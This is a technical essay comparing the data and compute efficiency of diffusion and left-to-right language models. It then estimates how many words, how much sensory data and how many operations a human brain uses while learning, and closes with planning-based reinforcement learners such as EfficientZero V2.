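Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 left-to-right models and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. After a compute-optimal single pass over 100 million tokens, the left-to-right model had a loss of 7.07 and the diffusion model 10.65. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.82, so the diffusion model had learned almost nothing.

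Longer training reversed the order. The best left-to-right model reached 3.71 after 50 epochs, and more training made it worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs, with no sign of overfitting. It used $1.24 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, about 29 times as much as the best left-to-right model. It also did better on eight of nine standard tests.

They also fitted the decay constant for repeated text and got about 500 for diffusion models and about 31 for left-to-right models. Muennighoff and colleagues got 15 for left-to-right models, which would make the gap even larger. With a constant of 500, 100 passes over the same text are worth 91 passes over fresh text. With 31, they are worth about 31. These values are relative to each model's own first pass, though, and a diffusion model gets much less from its first pass.

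Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar reversal at a larger scale. They trained each billion-parameter model on 96 billion tokens, but varied how many of those were unique, from 0.5 billion to all 96 billion. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as a left-to-right model with 1.5 billion. Since the diffusion model was still improving, they estimated that it was more than three times as data-efficient as the standard method.

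Diffusion models overtook left-to-right models later in training as the amount of unique text increased from 0.5 to 1.5 billion tokens. With more text than that, they did not overtake before the runs ended. They also overtook later when the text was better, and earlier when the models were larger. Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need over 100 times as many training FLOPs as left-to-right models to reach their full potential. If that figure and the threefold saving applied to the same pair of models, $k$ would be about 100, $s$ about 3 and $k/s$ about 33.

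The largest experiment trained models with 1.7 billion parameters for about 150 epochs on 10 billion unique tokens, mostly Python code. The diffusion model overtook the standard model early in training on one pair of programming tests, but only near the end on another. The amount of compute at which a developer should switch methods therefore depends partly on which test they care about.

### The crossover formula

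Prabhudesai and colleagues used their fitted laws to find the computation at which the two methods have the same loss. For $U$ unique tokens, it is

$$C_{\text{crit}} \approx 192 \times U^{2.174}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

For 100 million tokens, $U^{2.174}$ is about $2.5 \times 10^{17}$, so diffusion overtakes the standard method at $4.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 157 million parameters for 500 epochs, and about 16,000 times what a compute-optimal single pass over the same text requires.

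The exponent fits the general break-even condition fairly well. If $k/s$ were constant and developers enlarged their models in proportion to their text, the threshold would grow as $U^2$. The exponent is slightly higher than 2, so diffusion's disadvantage grows slowly with scale. Ten times as much text raises the threshold about 149-fold, instead of 100-fold.

For 100 trillion tokens, roughly the amount of distinct, usable text on the web, the formula gives $5 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, a million times the estimate for Grok 4. This figure is unreliable because it extrapolates the formula by a factor of a million in the amount of text. But even if it were a thousand times too high, training would still take a thousand times the estimate for Grok 4, so diffusion would not help a developer who had just run out of web text.

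The formula may well overestimate the compute diffusion needs to overtake left-to-right models. It puts the crossover for a billion tokens at $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, but diffusion overtook before $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in runs by Ni and colleagues on that much text. The crossover probably came earlier because they compared models of the same size at the same point in training, even when the left-to-right model was already overfitting. A developer would have stopped that model earlier or chosen a different size.

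### Retuning the standard method

Prabhudesai and colleagues used the usual weight decay of 0.1 throughout, and Ni and colleagues used it in their coding experiment. That is far too weak for a left-to-right model that sees the same text dozens of times, so it put the standard method at a disadvantage in these tests. Both groups had thought diffusion might be the one at a disadvantage, because they used settings developed for left-to-right models.

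In October 2025, Gao, Luo and colleagues reported signs of this in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on six tests. The standard model scored 46.8 percent and the diffusion model 48.1. Raising the standard model's weight decay to 0.5 brought it to 50.0. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, brought it to 51.3 when applied to the layers that process each token separately.

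In June 2026, Xu and colleagues compared left-to-right and diffusion models on 100 million unique tokens, with and without strong weight decay. They tuned the weight decay for the left-to-right models, which gave values of 0.8 to 1.6, and used the same values for the diffusion models.

| Loss by model size | 140 million | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, usual weight decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
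| Diffusion, usual weight decay | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Left-to-right, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

The 2025 result replicated with the usual weight decay. At the middle model size, diffusion's loss was 0.28 lower than the left-to-right model's. Retuning lowered the left-to-right loss by 0.46 and the diffusion loss by only 0.12, which put the left-to-right model ahead by 0.06. Most of diffusion's reported advantage therefore came from a weakly tuned baseline.

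The retuned left-to-right model of that size also needed only 16 epochs, while the diffusion schedule was 500. It used about $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, a nineteenth of the computation at which diffusion should overtake according to the formula. If the two methods reach about the same loss from the same text, $s$ is about 1 and $k$ is around 30, and the formula's crossover may not exist.

The retuning was somewhat uneven, because Xu and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for the left-to-right models but left diffusion's other settings as they were. At the middle size, diffusion's peak learning rate was a fifth of the left-to-right model's. Weight decay acts in proportion to the learning rate, so the same weight decay setting shrank the diffusion model's parameters a fifth as much per step. Diffusion might improve with its own search, and its deficit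 already shrinks from 0.11 to 0.02 between the smallest and largest models.

Some of Ni and colleagues' evidence also remains unexplained. They tried dropout and random masking in left-to-right models with a billion parameters, trained on a billion unique tokens, and both helped without closing the gap. Gao and colleagues used three times as much text and a smaller model, so overfitting was probably easier to control. Xu and colleagues' comparison goes up to only 664 million parameters and 100 million tokens. It is good evidence that the 2025 comparisons used too weak a baseline, but weaker evidence about the 10-billion-token coding result. Checking that result would require a new run with a properly tuned left-to-right model.

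### Why the diffusion loss is an upper bound

The losses in the table measure slightly different quantities. A left-to-right model gives an exact probability for a text, the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. A diffusion model can fill in the same text in many orders, and each order can give a different probability. Calculating all of these probabilities is impractical, so researchers average the loss over randomly chosen orders.

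That average is never lower than the true loss. Suppose there are only two orders, equally likely, and the model gives a sentence a probability of 0.1 in one and 0.4 in the other. The sentence's overall probability is 0.25, a loss of 1.39, but the losses for the two orders are 2.30 and 0.92, which average 1.61. The diffusion figure is therefore an upper bound on the true loss, and a model with a slightly higher figure isn't necessarily worse.

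*DUEL* (2026) introduced a way to calculate an exact loss for diffusion language models. At each step, developers usually have the model fill in the blank it is most confident about, which fixes the order. One can then reveal the true tokens in that order and multiply the probabilities the model gives them. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, scored the same single-pass diffusion models with both the exact loss and the upper bound. Their fitted scaling laws imply that the upper bound was about 0.05 too high at $10^{20}$ FLOP.

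With a correction of 0.05, the left-to-right model would still be ahead of diffusion at the smallest size in Xu and colleagues' comparison, the two would be about equal at the middle size, and diffusion would be slightly ahead at the largest. Nobody knows whether the correction is the same for models trained on repeated text, but it would have to be several times larger to restore the lead diffusion had before retuning.

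### Adding masking to left-to-right training

If diffusion models resist overfitting because of random masking, a developer could add masking to ordinary training and avoid most of the extra computation. Researchers disagree about how much of diffusion's benefit comes from masking. Gao and colleagues masked the inputs of a left-to-right model at random rates and found that its losses and test scores nearly matched those of diffusion. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that masking didn't help their left-to-right models, but that training on 16 different token orders brought the loss close to diffusion's. They concluded that the variety of orders mattered most.

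*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several changes separately on a model with 150 million parameters, trained on 75 million tokens. Masking 15 percent of the input lowered the best loss from 4.015 to 3.910. Training on half the texts backwards also gave 3.910, and replacing 15 percent of the input tokens with random ones gave 3.841. Combining random replacement, reversed text and predicting tokens further ahead gave 3.805. Training on text in different orders helps, but other kinds of variation can help as much or more.

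These gains probably overlap with those from weight decay, which Chen and colleagues set at only 0.033. Xu and colleagues' masked-input regularization, the second training task described earlier, tests what masking adds after weight decay has been tuned. If $x$ is the original text and $\tilde{x}$ is a copy with between 0 and 50 percent of its tokens masked, the model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}),$$

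where both terms are ordinary next-token losses. For a model with 140 million parameters, the improvement was just 0.003, compared with 0.105 from masking in Chen and colleagues' slightly larger model. The two methods apply masking differently, but the contrast suggests that at this size strong weight decay had already removed most of the overfitting that masking could prevent.

Masking helped larger models more. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, it lowered the average loss from 3.347 to 3.317, and it also helped on a separate collection of code. The most striking test result, a rise from 45 to 55 percent on a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, isn't strong evidence of better reading because random guessing scores 50 percent. Masking doubles the computation per step, which is still far below diffusion's increase, and the finished model writes from left to right as usual.

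In *Dual-objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) also found a benefit from mixing left-to-right and masked-diffusion training. They trained 50 models with different amounts of data repetition, and the mixture was best in every setting they tested.

### Cheaper diffusion models

Diffusion's computing requirements are also falling. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models and measured how much computation each type of diffusion model needed to match a left-to-right model. All the runs were compute-optimal, with budgets of up to $10^{20}$ FLOP, and none used scarce, repeated text.

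| Diffusion model | Computation relative to left-to-right |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored by the upper bound | 17.8 times |
| The same models, scored exactly | 12.8 times |
| Improved design, blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 times |
| Improved design, blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| Improved design, blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

The improved design writes blocks of tokens from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block. One part of the network reads the finished text and another fills in the current block, which reduces the compute needed for each training step. At a compute budget three times the largest used to fit the scaling laws, the gap between this design and the left-to-right model was almost exactly as predicted for blocks of 16 and 32 tokens.

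If these savings carried over to repeated text, diffusion would need a much smaller data advantage to be worthwhile. But shorter blocks make diffusion more like the standard method, and a block of one token is ordinary left-to-right prediction. A block of four tokens can be masked in only 16 ways, so short blocks may lose some of the variety that makes repeated text useful. Testing this would require training these models for many epochs, with both methods properly tuned.

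### The right rival for a new method

The standard recipe was tuned for years on plentiful text, so it is the right baseline for a method meant to save computation, but a method meant to save data should be compared with a left-to-right model retuned for scarce data. Retuning means searching again for the best weight decay, dropout, model size and number of epochs, and stopping before the loss starts to rise. The new method should get the same search, which diffusion hasn't yet had.

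Retuning can save as much data as a new algorithm. Ni and colleagues reported that diffusion gave a data saving of a little over threefold, while Kim and colleagues' best ensemble of left-to-right models gave a 3.75-fold saving.

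## How much data and computation does a human brain use to learn?

Word counts suggest that the brain has a very large data-saving factor $s$. Its compute-per-sample factor $k$ is harder to estimate, because researchers have to infer the brain's operation count from anatomy.

### Words heard and read

The usual figure of 100 million words by age 12 or 13 is a generous round number. Gilkerson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that children under four hear a few million adult words a year. At that rate, they would hear only tens of millions by age 12.

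In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person takes in 200 million words during childhood. Qwen3's training text is about 27 trillion words, or 135,000 times as many. Patel points out that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million. A deaf child can't overhear a conversation in the next room, and sees a sign only when looking at the signer, but can still become fluent.

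Children also choose some of their data, since they ask questions and get corrections, and this can greatly reduce how much data they need. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a scale of a million steps where the answer changes from no to yes. It needs 20 questions if it always asks about the middle of the remaining range. After 20 randomly chosen examples, it would typically have narrowed the point down only to a range of about 100,000 steps. Part of a child's advantage may therefore come from how it gets its data, and an algorithm that learned from a fixed set of text would lack that advantage.

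### Counting what the senses take in

Most of the data that reaches a child's brain isn't language. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a child receives about $1.15 \times 10^{15}$ bytes through its eyes in its first four years. He assumed that the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres in total, that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, and that the child is awake for 16,000 hours. A language model's training set of 10 trillion tokens, stored at two bytes each, is $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, so by this estimate a four-year-old has seen about 57 times as much data as the model.

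LeCun's assumption of 10 bytes (80 bits) a second per fibre is too high. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and used a grid of electrodes to record from ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. They calculated the information in each cell's spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons send) by taking the spikes' total variability and subtracting the variability between repeats of the same film, which is noise. The average rates for different types of cell were 6 to 13 bits a second.

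The total for the guinea pig's roughly 100,000 ganglion cells was about 875,000 bits a second. A human retina has about ten times as many of these cells, so Live Science put the human rate at roughly 10 million bits a second. Other estimates are lower. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, estimates that about a million bits a second leave the retina and only 10,000 of them reach the main input layer of the visual cortex.

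The table multiplies each rate by 20 years of waking life, or about $4 \times 10^8$ seconds, and compares the result with the 72 terabytes needed to store Qwen3's training text.

| Estimate of visual input | Bits per second | Terabytes in 20 years | Relative to Qwen3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, both eyes | 160 million | 8,000 | 110 times |
| Koch and colleagues, scaled to one human eye | 10 million | 500 | 7 times |
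| *The restless brain*, leaving the retina | 1 million | 50 | 0.7 times |
| *The restless brain*, reaching the visual cortex | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.007 times |

The second row counts only one eye because both eyes see nearly the same scene. Its figure is probably still too high, since Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, although neighbouring cells carry some of the same information. Measured rates per cell also vary. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists 13 to 21 bits a second from another guinea pig experiment, but only 2 to 3 from rabbit cells responding to flashing spots.

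Stored size also overstates how much information the text contains. The Chinchilla law's estimate for the entropy of text is 1.82 nats per token, or about 2.6 bits, while each token is stored as 16 bits. Using 2.6 bits would multiply every ratio in the table by about six. But a child who spends an afternoon in one room also receives very predictable sensory input, so it would be unfair to compress only the text.

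Counting everything the eyes send could therefore eliminate or even reverse the brain's data advantage. But Patel estimates that all sensory input up to adulthood is equivalent to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. By his figures, Qwen3 was still trained on between a hundred and a few thousand times as much data as a person receives.

### Blind and deafblind people

Byrnes points out that blind and deafblind people are about as capable as anyone else, except at things that directly need the missing sense. This suggests that visual data doesn't explain human intelligence, because if it did, people born blind should be at a great disadvantage. Byrnes estimates that more than 99 percent of sensory data is visual. At the estimated total of 10 million bits a second, the other senses would then supply less than about 5 terabytes in 20 years, a fourteenth of Qwen3's text.

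This is good evidence that the quantity of visual data matters little for general intelligence, but sensory experience may still help children learn language. A blind child still handles cups, bumps into chairs and hears people react, and may need only a little of this to learn what words refer to. A model trained only on text has to work this out from how writers use the words. Even a small number of bits of sensory experience could therefore explain part of the difference in word counts.

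The comparison should also count the same kinds of data for humans and models. Many current models train on images and video, so if the count for a child includes what the child sees, the count for these models must include those too. For a model trained only on text, the closest human equivalent is a blind person.

### Evolution and the genome

Natural selection shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a language model starts from random weights. Many people conclude that evolution was the brain's pretraining, and that the child's 200 million words are only the last stage of training.

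The usual reply is that the genome is too small to contain a trained network. Patel gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but it has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters and so worth 2 bits, which makes 0.75 gigabytes. Even at one byte per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes, more than 6,000 times as much. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, so the genome contains at most one bit for every 17,000 of them. Evolution therefore can't have set the strength of each synapse individually, and most of that detail has to come from growth and learning.

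That reply rules out inheriting knowledge as trained parameters, but a useful assumption can be very short. For example, the rule that makes a network convolutional takes only a line or two. Patel himself suggests that evolution found good settings and loss functions for learning, and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has argued to him that the loss functions mattered more. Those loss functions would include inborn drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and an interest in other people.

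The genome could also hold about eight times as much information as the words a child hears, since 200 million words contain about 90 megabytes at 2.6 bits per token. Only part of the genome affects the brain, and none of it is specific to English or Japanese, but there is plenty of room for assumptions about objects, causes, people and the general form of language.

A brain-like algorithm that copied the learning rule without these assumptions could therefore have a much smaller $s$ than a person. Engineers might be able to design the assumptions by hand or search for them automatically. They would run that search only once, and its computation wouldn't be included in $k$.

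Patel's second reply, which doesn't depend on the size of the genome, is that even if pretraining on trillions of tokens only brings a model up to the starting point that evolution gave people, the model should then learn new skills about as quickly as they do. But a pretrained model still needs hundreds of experts for each new skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without 100 professors.

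### Earlier experience

Adults learn new tasks quickly partly because they already know a lot about the world. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues measured this by removing familiar cues from a simple video game about climbing ladders and avoiding hazards. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, added distracting blocks, and covered the background with textures that hid which surfaces a player could stand on. In other versions, they made things that worked the same way look different, or turned the game on its side so that gravity pulled sideways.

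Most of these changes made people much slower. Masking the main visual cues about objects all at once raised the average time to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising the moves.

Familiar-looking objects were therefore worth at least a factor of ten in this game. The full value of earlier experience is probably larger, because even in the hardest version people knew that objects persist and actions have effects, and they knew how to navigate a space. On a smaller game, Dubey and colleagues also tested a program that learned by seeking novelty. Hiding the meaning of objects hardly affected it, because it had not previously learned that ladders are for climbing or that spikes are dangerous.

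Comparing an adult's first hour at a game with the whole training of a program that starts from nothing greatly exaggerates the difference in learning ability. The word counts don't have this problem, because they include everything the child has heard since birth.

Driving is harder to judge. Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with a self-driving company's data. But he argues that no existing general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it, because it would be far easier than what the companies do now.

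Hardware may be part of the explanation. One version of Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has roughly 3,000 times as many synapses, and smaller models need more data. Under the Chinchilla law, however, enlarging a model reduces the data it needs only up to a point, so the car's limited memory is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

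### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough public estimate of the brain's computation. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method counts the signals that pass between neurons. A neuron sends a spike when its inputs push its voltage high enough, and the spike travels through synapses to thousands of other neurons. Carlsmith reasons that processes inside a cell affect a person's abilities only if they change the signals the cell sends to others, so a model of the signalling should be enough.

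He multiplies three numbers:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | $10^{14}$ | $10^{15}$ |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOPs per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOPs per second for the whole brain | $10^{13}$ | $10^{17}$ |

The firing rate is much lower than in many older estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes a second. Neurons can fire that fast, but the brain can't supply enough energy for all of them to do so. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie estimated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes a second.

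One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse, since a computer can represent that with a single addition. The higher figure of 100 allows for more complicated effects, such as a synapse's influence building up and fading over about 20 milliseconds.

Carlsmith concludes that $10^{15}$ FLOPs per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than $10^{21}$ is required. These are estimates of how much computation is enough, not of the minimum, because a design more efficient than the brain's might need less.

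He also stresses that nobody can check these numbers against a working simulation. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but they still can't build a simulated worm that behaves like a real one in a wide range of situations.

### Byrnes's lower estimate

Byrnes thinks $10^{14}$ FLOPs per second is a very conservative upper bound for running a human-level system. He uses the same method, but chooses the lower values for synapses and firing rates and allows one FLOP per spike. In one theory of the cortex that he finds plausible, a neuron's branches mostly check whether certain groups of inputs are active together. That requires only simple logic, which could take less than one FLOP per spike.

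His other reason is that programmers don't have to simulate neurons at all. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which takes far fewer operations than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator and having the simulated calculator multiply them. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* gives the example of 30 neurons wired in a loop to produce a regular rhythm, which a program could replace with one line that calculates a sine wave. He thinks such shortcuts could reduce the computation by a factor of around 100.

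The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, shows how large the difference can be. Its processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce the console's behaviour exactly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, whose clock was a thousand times faster. Less exact programs had run the same games on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. The people who wrote those programs understood which details the games depended on, but nobody has that understanding of the brain yet.

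### Computation inside neurons

Some neuroscientists think that a single neuron does far more than add up its inputs. Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2021 that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Byrnes replies that a complicated object can serve a simple function. Engineers describe a transistor with a 22-parameter physical model, but in a computer chip it is just a switch.

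Deciding when to fire may also take more computation than Byrnes allows. According to Carlsmith, simple neuron models that update every millisecond need 5,000 to 13,000 FLOPs per second for each neuron. For 100 billion neurons, that is between $5 \times 10^{14}$ and $1.3 \times 10^{15}$, which exceeds Byrnes's figure for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks electrical currents through the cell's membrane, needs about a million per neuron, or $10^{17}$ in total. This much computation is necessary only if the brain's abilities depend on that much detail in every neuron.

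Learning could take more computation than signalling. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, estimates about 1,000 FLOPs per second for each synapse, because the chemistry that changes a synapse's strength involves around ten interacting quantities that change about 100 times a second. For $10^{14}$ synapses, that also gives $10^{17}$ FLOPs per second. Chemical changes too slow to affect a thought that takes a fraction of a second can still affect what a person learns. Dalrymple says his estimate would be much lower for a brain that had finished learning. Byrnes's $10^{14}$ was meant mainly for running a trained system, so it may be too low for the 20 years of learning that matter here.

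### Sparse activity and memory traffic

Carlsmith counts an operation only when a spike reaches a synapse, and at any moment the great majority of synapses are idle. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOPs per second, even at one operation per update. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply large, full tables of numbers, so on a sparse network they can waste much of their arithmetic multiplying by zero. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem rather than a fact about the brain, and chip designers have started working on it.

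Memory may be a more serious obstacle. A synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, whereas a computer has to move the strength from memory to the processor. Byrnes's example chip, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming chip, performs about $8 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs per second but reads only $10^{12}$ bytes per second. If each operation had to read a new one-byte connection strength from memory, a calculation with $10^{14}$ operations per second would take about 100 of these chips. Jacob Cannell, who has also written about the computing needs of brain-like AI, argues that training such a system would take roughly 1,000 chips because of memory rather than arithmetic.

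Byrnes doubts that a computer would have to store anything for most synapses. He guesses, by comparison with language models, that the brain's knowledge would compress into about 10 gigabytes, which is less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse. A 4090 could read that much data 100 times a second. The 10-gigabyte guess is the most speculative part of his case, since it assumes that most synapses are redundant or do work that a chip can do some other way.

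### The brain's total

Twenty years is about $6 \times 10^8$ seconds. At $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ FLOPs per second, the brain performs between $6 \times 10^{22}$ and $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs in that time. A language model with a trillion parameters takes about $6 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs per training token, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ per word. A compute-optimal training run for this model would use about 20 trillion tokens.

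| | Language model | Brain at $10^{14}$ FLOPs per second | Brain at $10^{15}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 15 trillion | 200 million | 200 million |
| FLOPs per word | $8 \times 10^{12}$ | $3 \times 10^{14}$ | $3 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Total FLOPs | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | $6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| $s$ | 1 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| $k$ | 1 | 38 | 375 |
| $k/s$ | 1 | 1/2,000 | 1/200 |

On these figures, the brain uses tens or hundreds of times more computation per word than the model, but far less in total. An algorithm that matched the brain would therefore outperform the model at any given amount of computation.

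The values of $s$ and $k$ depend heavily on treating words as the samples. All of the brain's activity counts towards its words here, including what it does while the child sleeps, runs or looks out of the window. If the samples are instead all the sensory data, both factors shrink together:

| What counts as data | $s$ | $k$ | $k/s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 75,000 | 38 to 375 | 1/2,000 to 1/200 |
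| All the senses, taken as 100 billion tokens | 200 | 0.1 to 1 | 1/2,000 to 1/200 |
| Visual data, at 10 million bits per second | 0.08 | 0.00004 to 0.0004 | 1/2,000 to 1/200 |

In the last row, the brain uses about 12 times as much data as the model and does very little computation on each bit. The ratio $k/s$ stays the same because it compares two totals, and neither total depends on what counts as a sample. The argument over sensory data therefore has no effect on whether the brain uses less computation than a language model. That depends on how many operations the brain performs per second:

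| Assumption about the brain | FLOPs per second | Total over 20 years, relative to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's figure | $10^{14}$ | 1/2,000 |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" | $10^{15}$ | 1/200 |
| Carlsmith's high end, or Dalrymple's estimate | $10^{17}$ | 1/2 |
| $10^{15}$ synapses, each updated every millisecond | $10^{18}$ | 5 times |

The two totals would be equal if the brain performed $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs per second. Most of Carlsmith's range is well below that, so the brain probably uses less computation than the largest training runs. But estimates that account for learning inside synapses come close to that figure, and the brain would lose its advantage if synapses were a few times more complicated than Dalrymple thinks.

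The choice of language model matters almost as much, and there is no correct choice because no model has the same abilities as a person. Chinchilla took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs to train, which is about what a brain uses in 20 years at $10^{15}$ FLOPs per second. At that rate, a 20-year-old has learned from far fewer words than Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation, but can do many things that Chinchilla couldn't.

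### From the brain to a computer

The word and operation counts don't show that an algorithm on chips would do as well. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra included a similar calculation in a draft forecast of AI progress. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, she multiplied $10^{15}$ FLOPs per second by about 30 years to get $10^{24}$ FLOPs, then multiplied that by about 1,000 because she expected computers to learn less efficiently than brains. Her adjustment raises the estimate from below the trillion-parameter model's total to about eight times that total, at $10^{27}$ FLOPs.

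One of her reasons was that many current models already need far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Another was that human inventions generally take more energy to make and run than their natural counterparts. Byrnes thinks this second reason counts the same inefficiency twice. At about 5 billion FLOPs per joule, a computer needs 200 kilowatts to perform $10^{15}$ FLOPs per second, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. Converting the brain's activity into FLOPs therefore already allows for a computer that is 10,000 times less energy-efficient than the brain, and a further factor of 1,000 would raise the computer's power use to 200 megawatts.

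He is right that the energy comparison doesn't justify the extra factor. But he expects the factor to be well below 1, which assumes that people will discover the brain's learning algorithm and understand it well enough to leave out the irrelevant biology. The essay states this kind of assumption without trying to prove it. Carlsmith's estimate also assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

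Combining the most favourable estimates of $s$ and $k$ is also risky, because they may not belong to the same algorithm. The estimate of 200 million words is for a complete human brain, with its inherited drives, its body and all 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes's operation count is low because it leaves much of that out. Some of his critics think the brain learns from little data because it has many more synapses than it needs to store what it knows. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their larger models did better on a fixed amount of text when they also used strong weight decay. If the critics are right, compressing the brain's 100 trillion synapses into 10 gigabytes would save computation but lose some of the ability to learn from so few words.

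## Do brain-inspired learning methods save data, computation or both?

Anatomy is only a loose guide to what a brain-like algorithm would need on ordinary chips. A more direct test is to run programs that borrow something from the brain, such as planning, memory replay or a rule for changing synapses. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* treats saving data and saving energy as separate lessons. A program could likewise save data without saving computation, so each method should be tested for both.

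### Planning and replay in EfficientZero V2

Model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent plans or practises inside a learned model of its world, may be something that brains do and language models don't. Byrnes lists it as one of their differences. A critic on the forum LessWrong, who thinks Byrnes greatly underestimates the computation needed for training, agrees that the brain probably uses some form of it.

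*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested one of the most data-efficient programs of this kind. The main benchmark was Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games in which a program can make 100,000 decisions per game, or about two hours of play. The program starts each game with random parameters, so those two hours are all the experience it has.

EfficientZero V2 learns four functions. The first compresses the screen into a short list of numbers. The second predicts how that list will change and what reward will follow if the player takes a given action. The third suggests promising actions, and the fourth estimates the reward still to come. Before each move, the program tries eight candidate actions in its learned model, for 16 simulated steps in total. It drops the weaker candidates early so it can look further ahead with the better ones. In training, the third function then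 learns to suggest the action that the search chose.

The program also stores its experience and, for every real step, does one update on 256 stored moments, so it trains on each moment 256 times on average. It also searches again from the stored moments with its latest model, because its original plans came from a less accurate one. If it does this once for each moment in the batch, it takes 4,096 simulated steps for every real step, compared with the 16 it used to choose the action, so most of the extra computation goes into reprocessing stored experience.

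The program's median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a person scores 1. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. The median is more informative because two games, Breakout and Demon Attack, account for about two-fifths of the mean.

The program failed badly in some games. In Freeway, where the player scores only by crossing a busy road, it scored 0 and the person 29.6. In the detective game Private Eye, it scored 99.8 and the person 69,571. Byrnes's critic partly attributes this to people's earlier experience, since a program without any may rarely find a reward to learn from. An inborn drive like curiosity can help. DeepMind's Agent57, which receives extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a larger Atari set, but it needed far more than two hours of play.

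Planning may not be responsible for most of the data saving. BBF, a rival program, has no model of the game and never plans. It uses a larger network and more updates per real step. With the same two hours of play, it reached a mean score of 2.25 and a median of 0.92, and it beat EfficientZero V2 on 10 of the 26 games. Wang and colleagues note that EfficientZero V2 has fewer parameters and replays its data less than BBF, but they don't report either program's total computation on Atari.

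They measured computation only on Walker Run, a task in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. The baseline there was TD-MPC2, another program that plans with a learned model.

| Walker Run | EfficientZero V2 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.3 million | 4.9 million |
| States predicted per decision | 32 | 9,216 |
| FLOPs per decision | $4.7 \times 10^7$ | $3.6 \times 10^{10}$ |
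| Hours per 100,000 training steps | 2.7 | 3.3 |

EfficientZero V2 used about 770 times fewer operations per decision than TD-MPC2 but trained only 18 percent faster. Wang and colleagues explain that the two programs have similar training procedures, and they attribute the remaining difference in time to running parts of the work in parallel. The saving per decision matters for a robot with a small onboard computer, but it is a poor guide to the total computation needed for learning. TD-MPC2 also scored higher on this task, 781 to 657, when both programs learned from direct measurements of the body instead of images.

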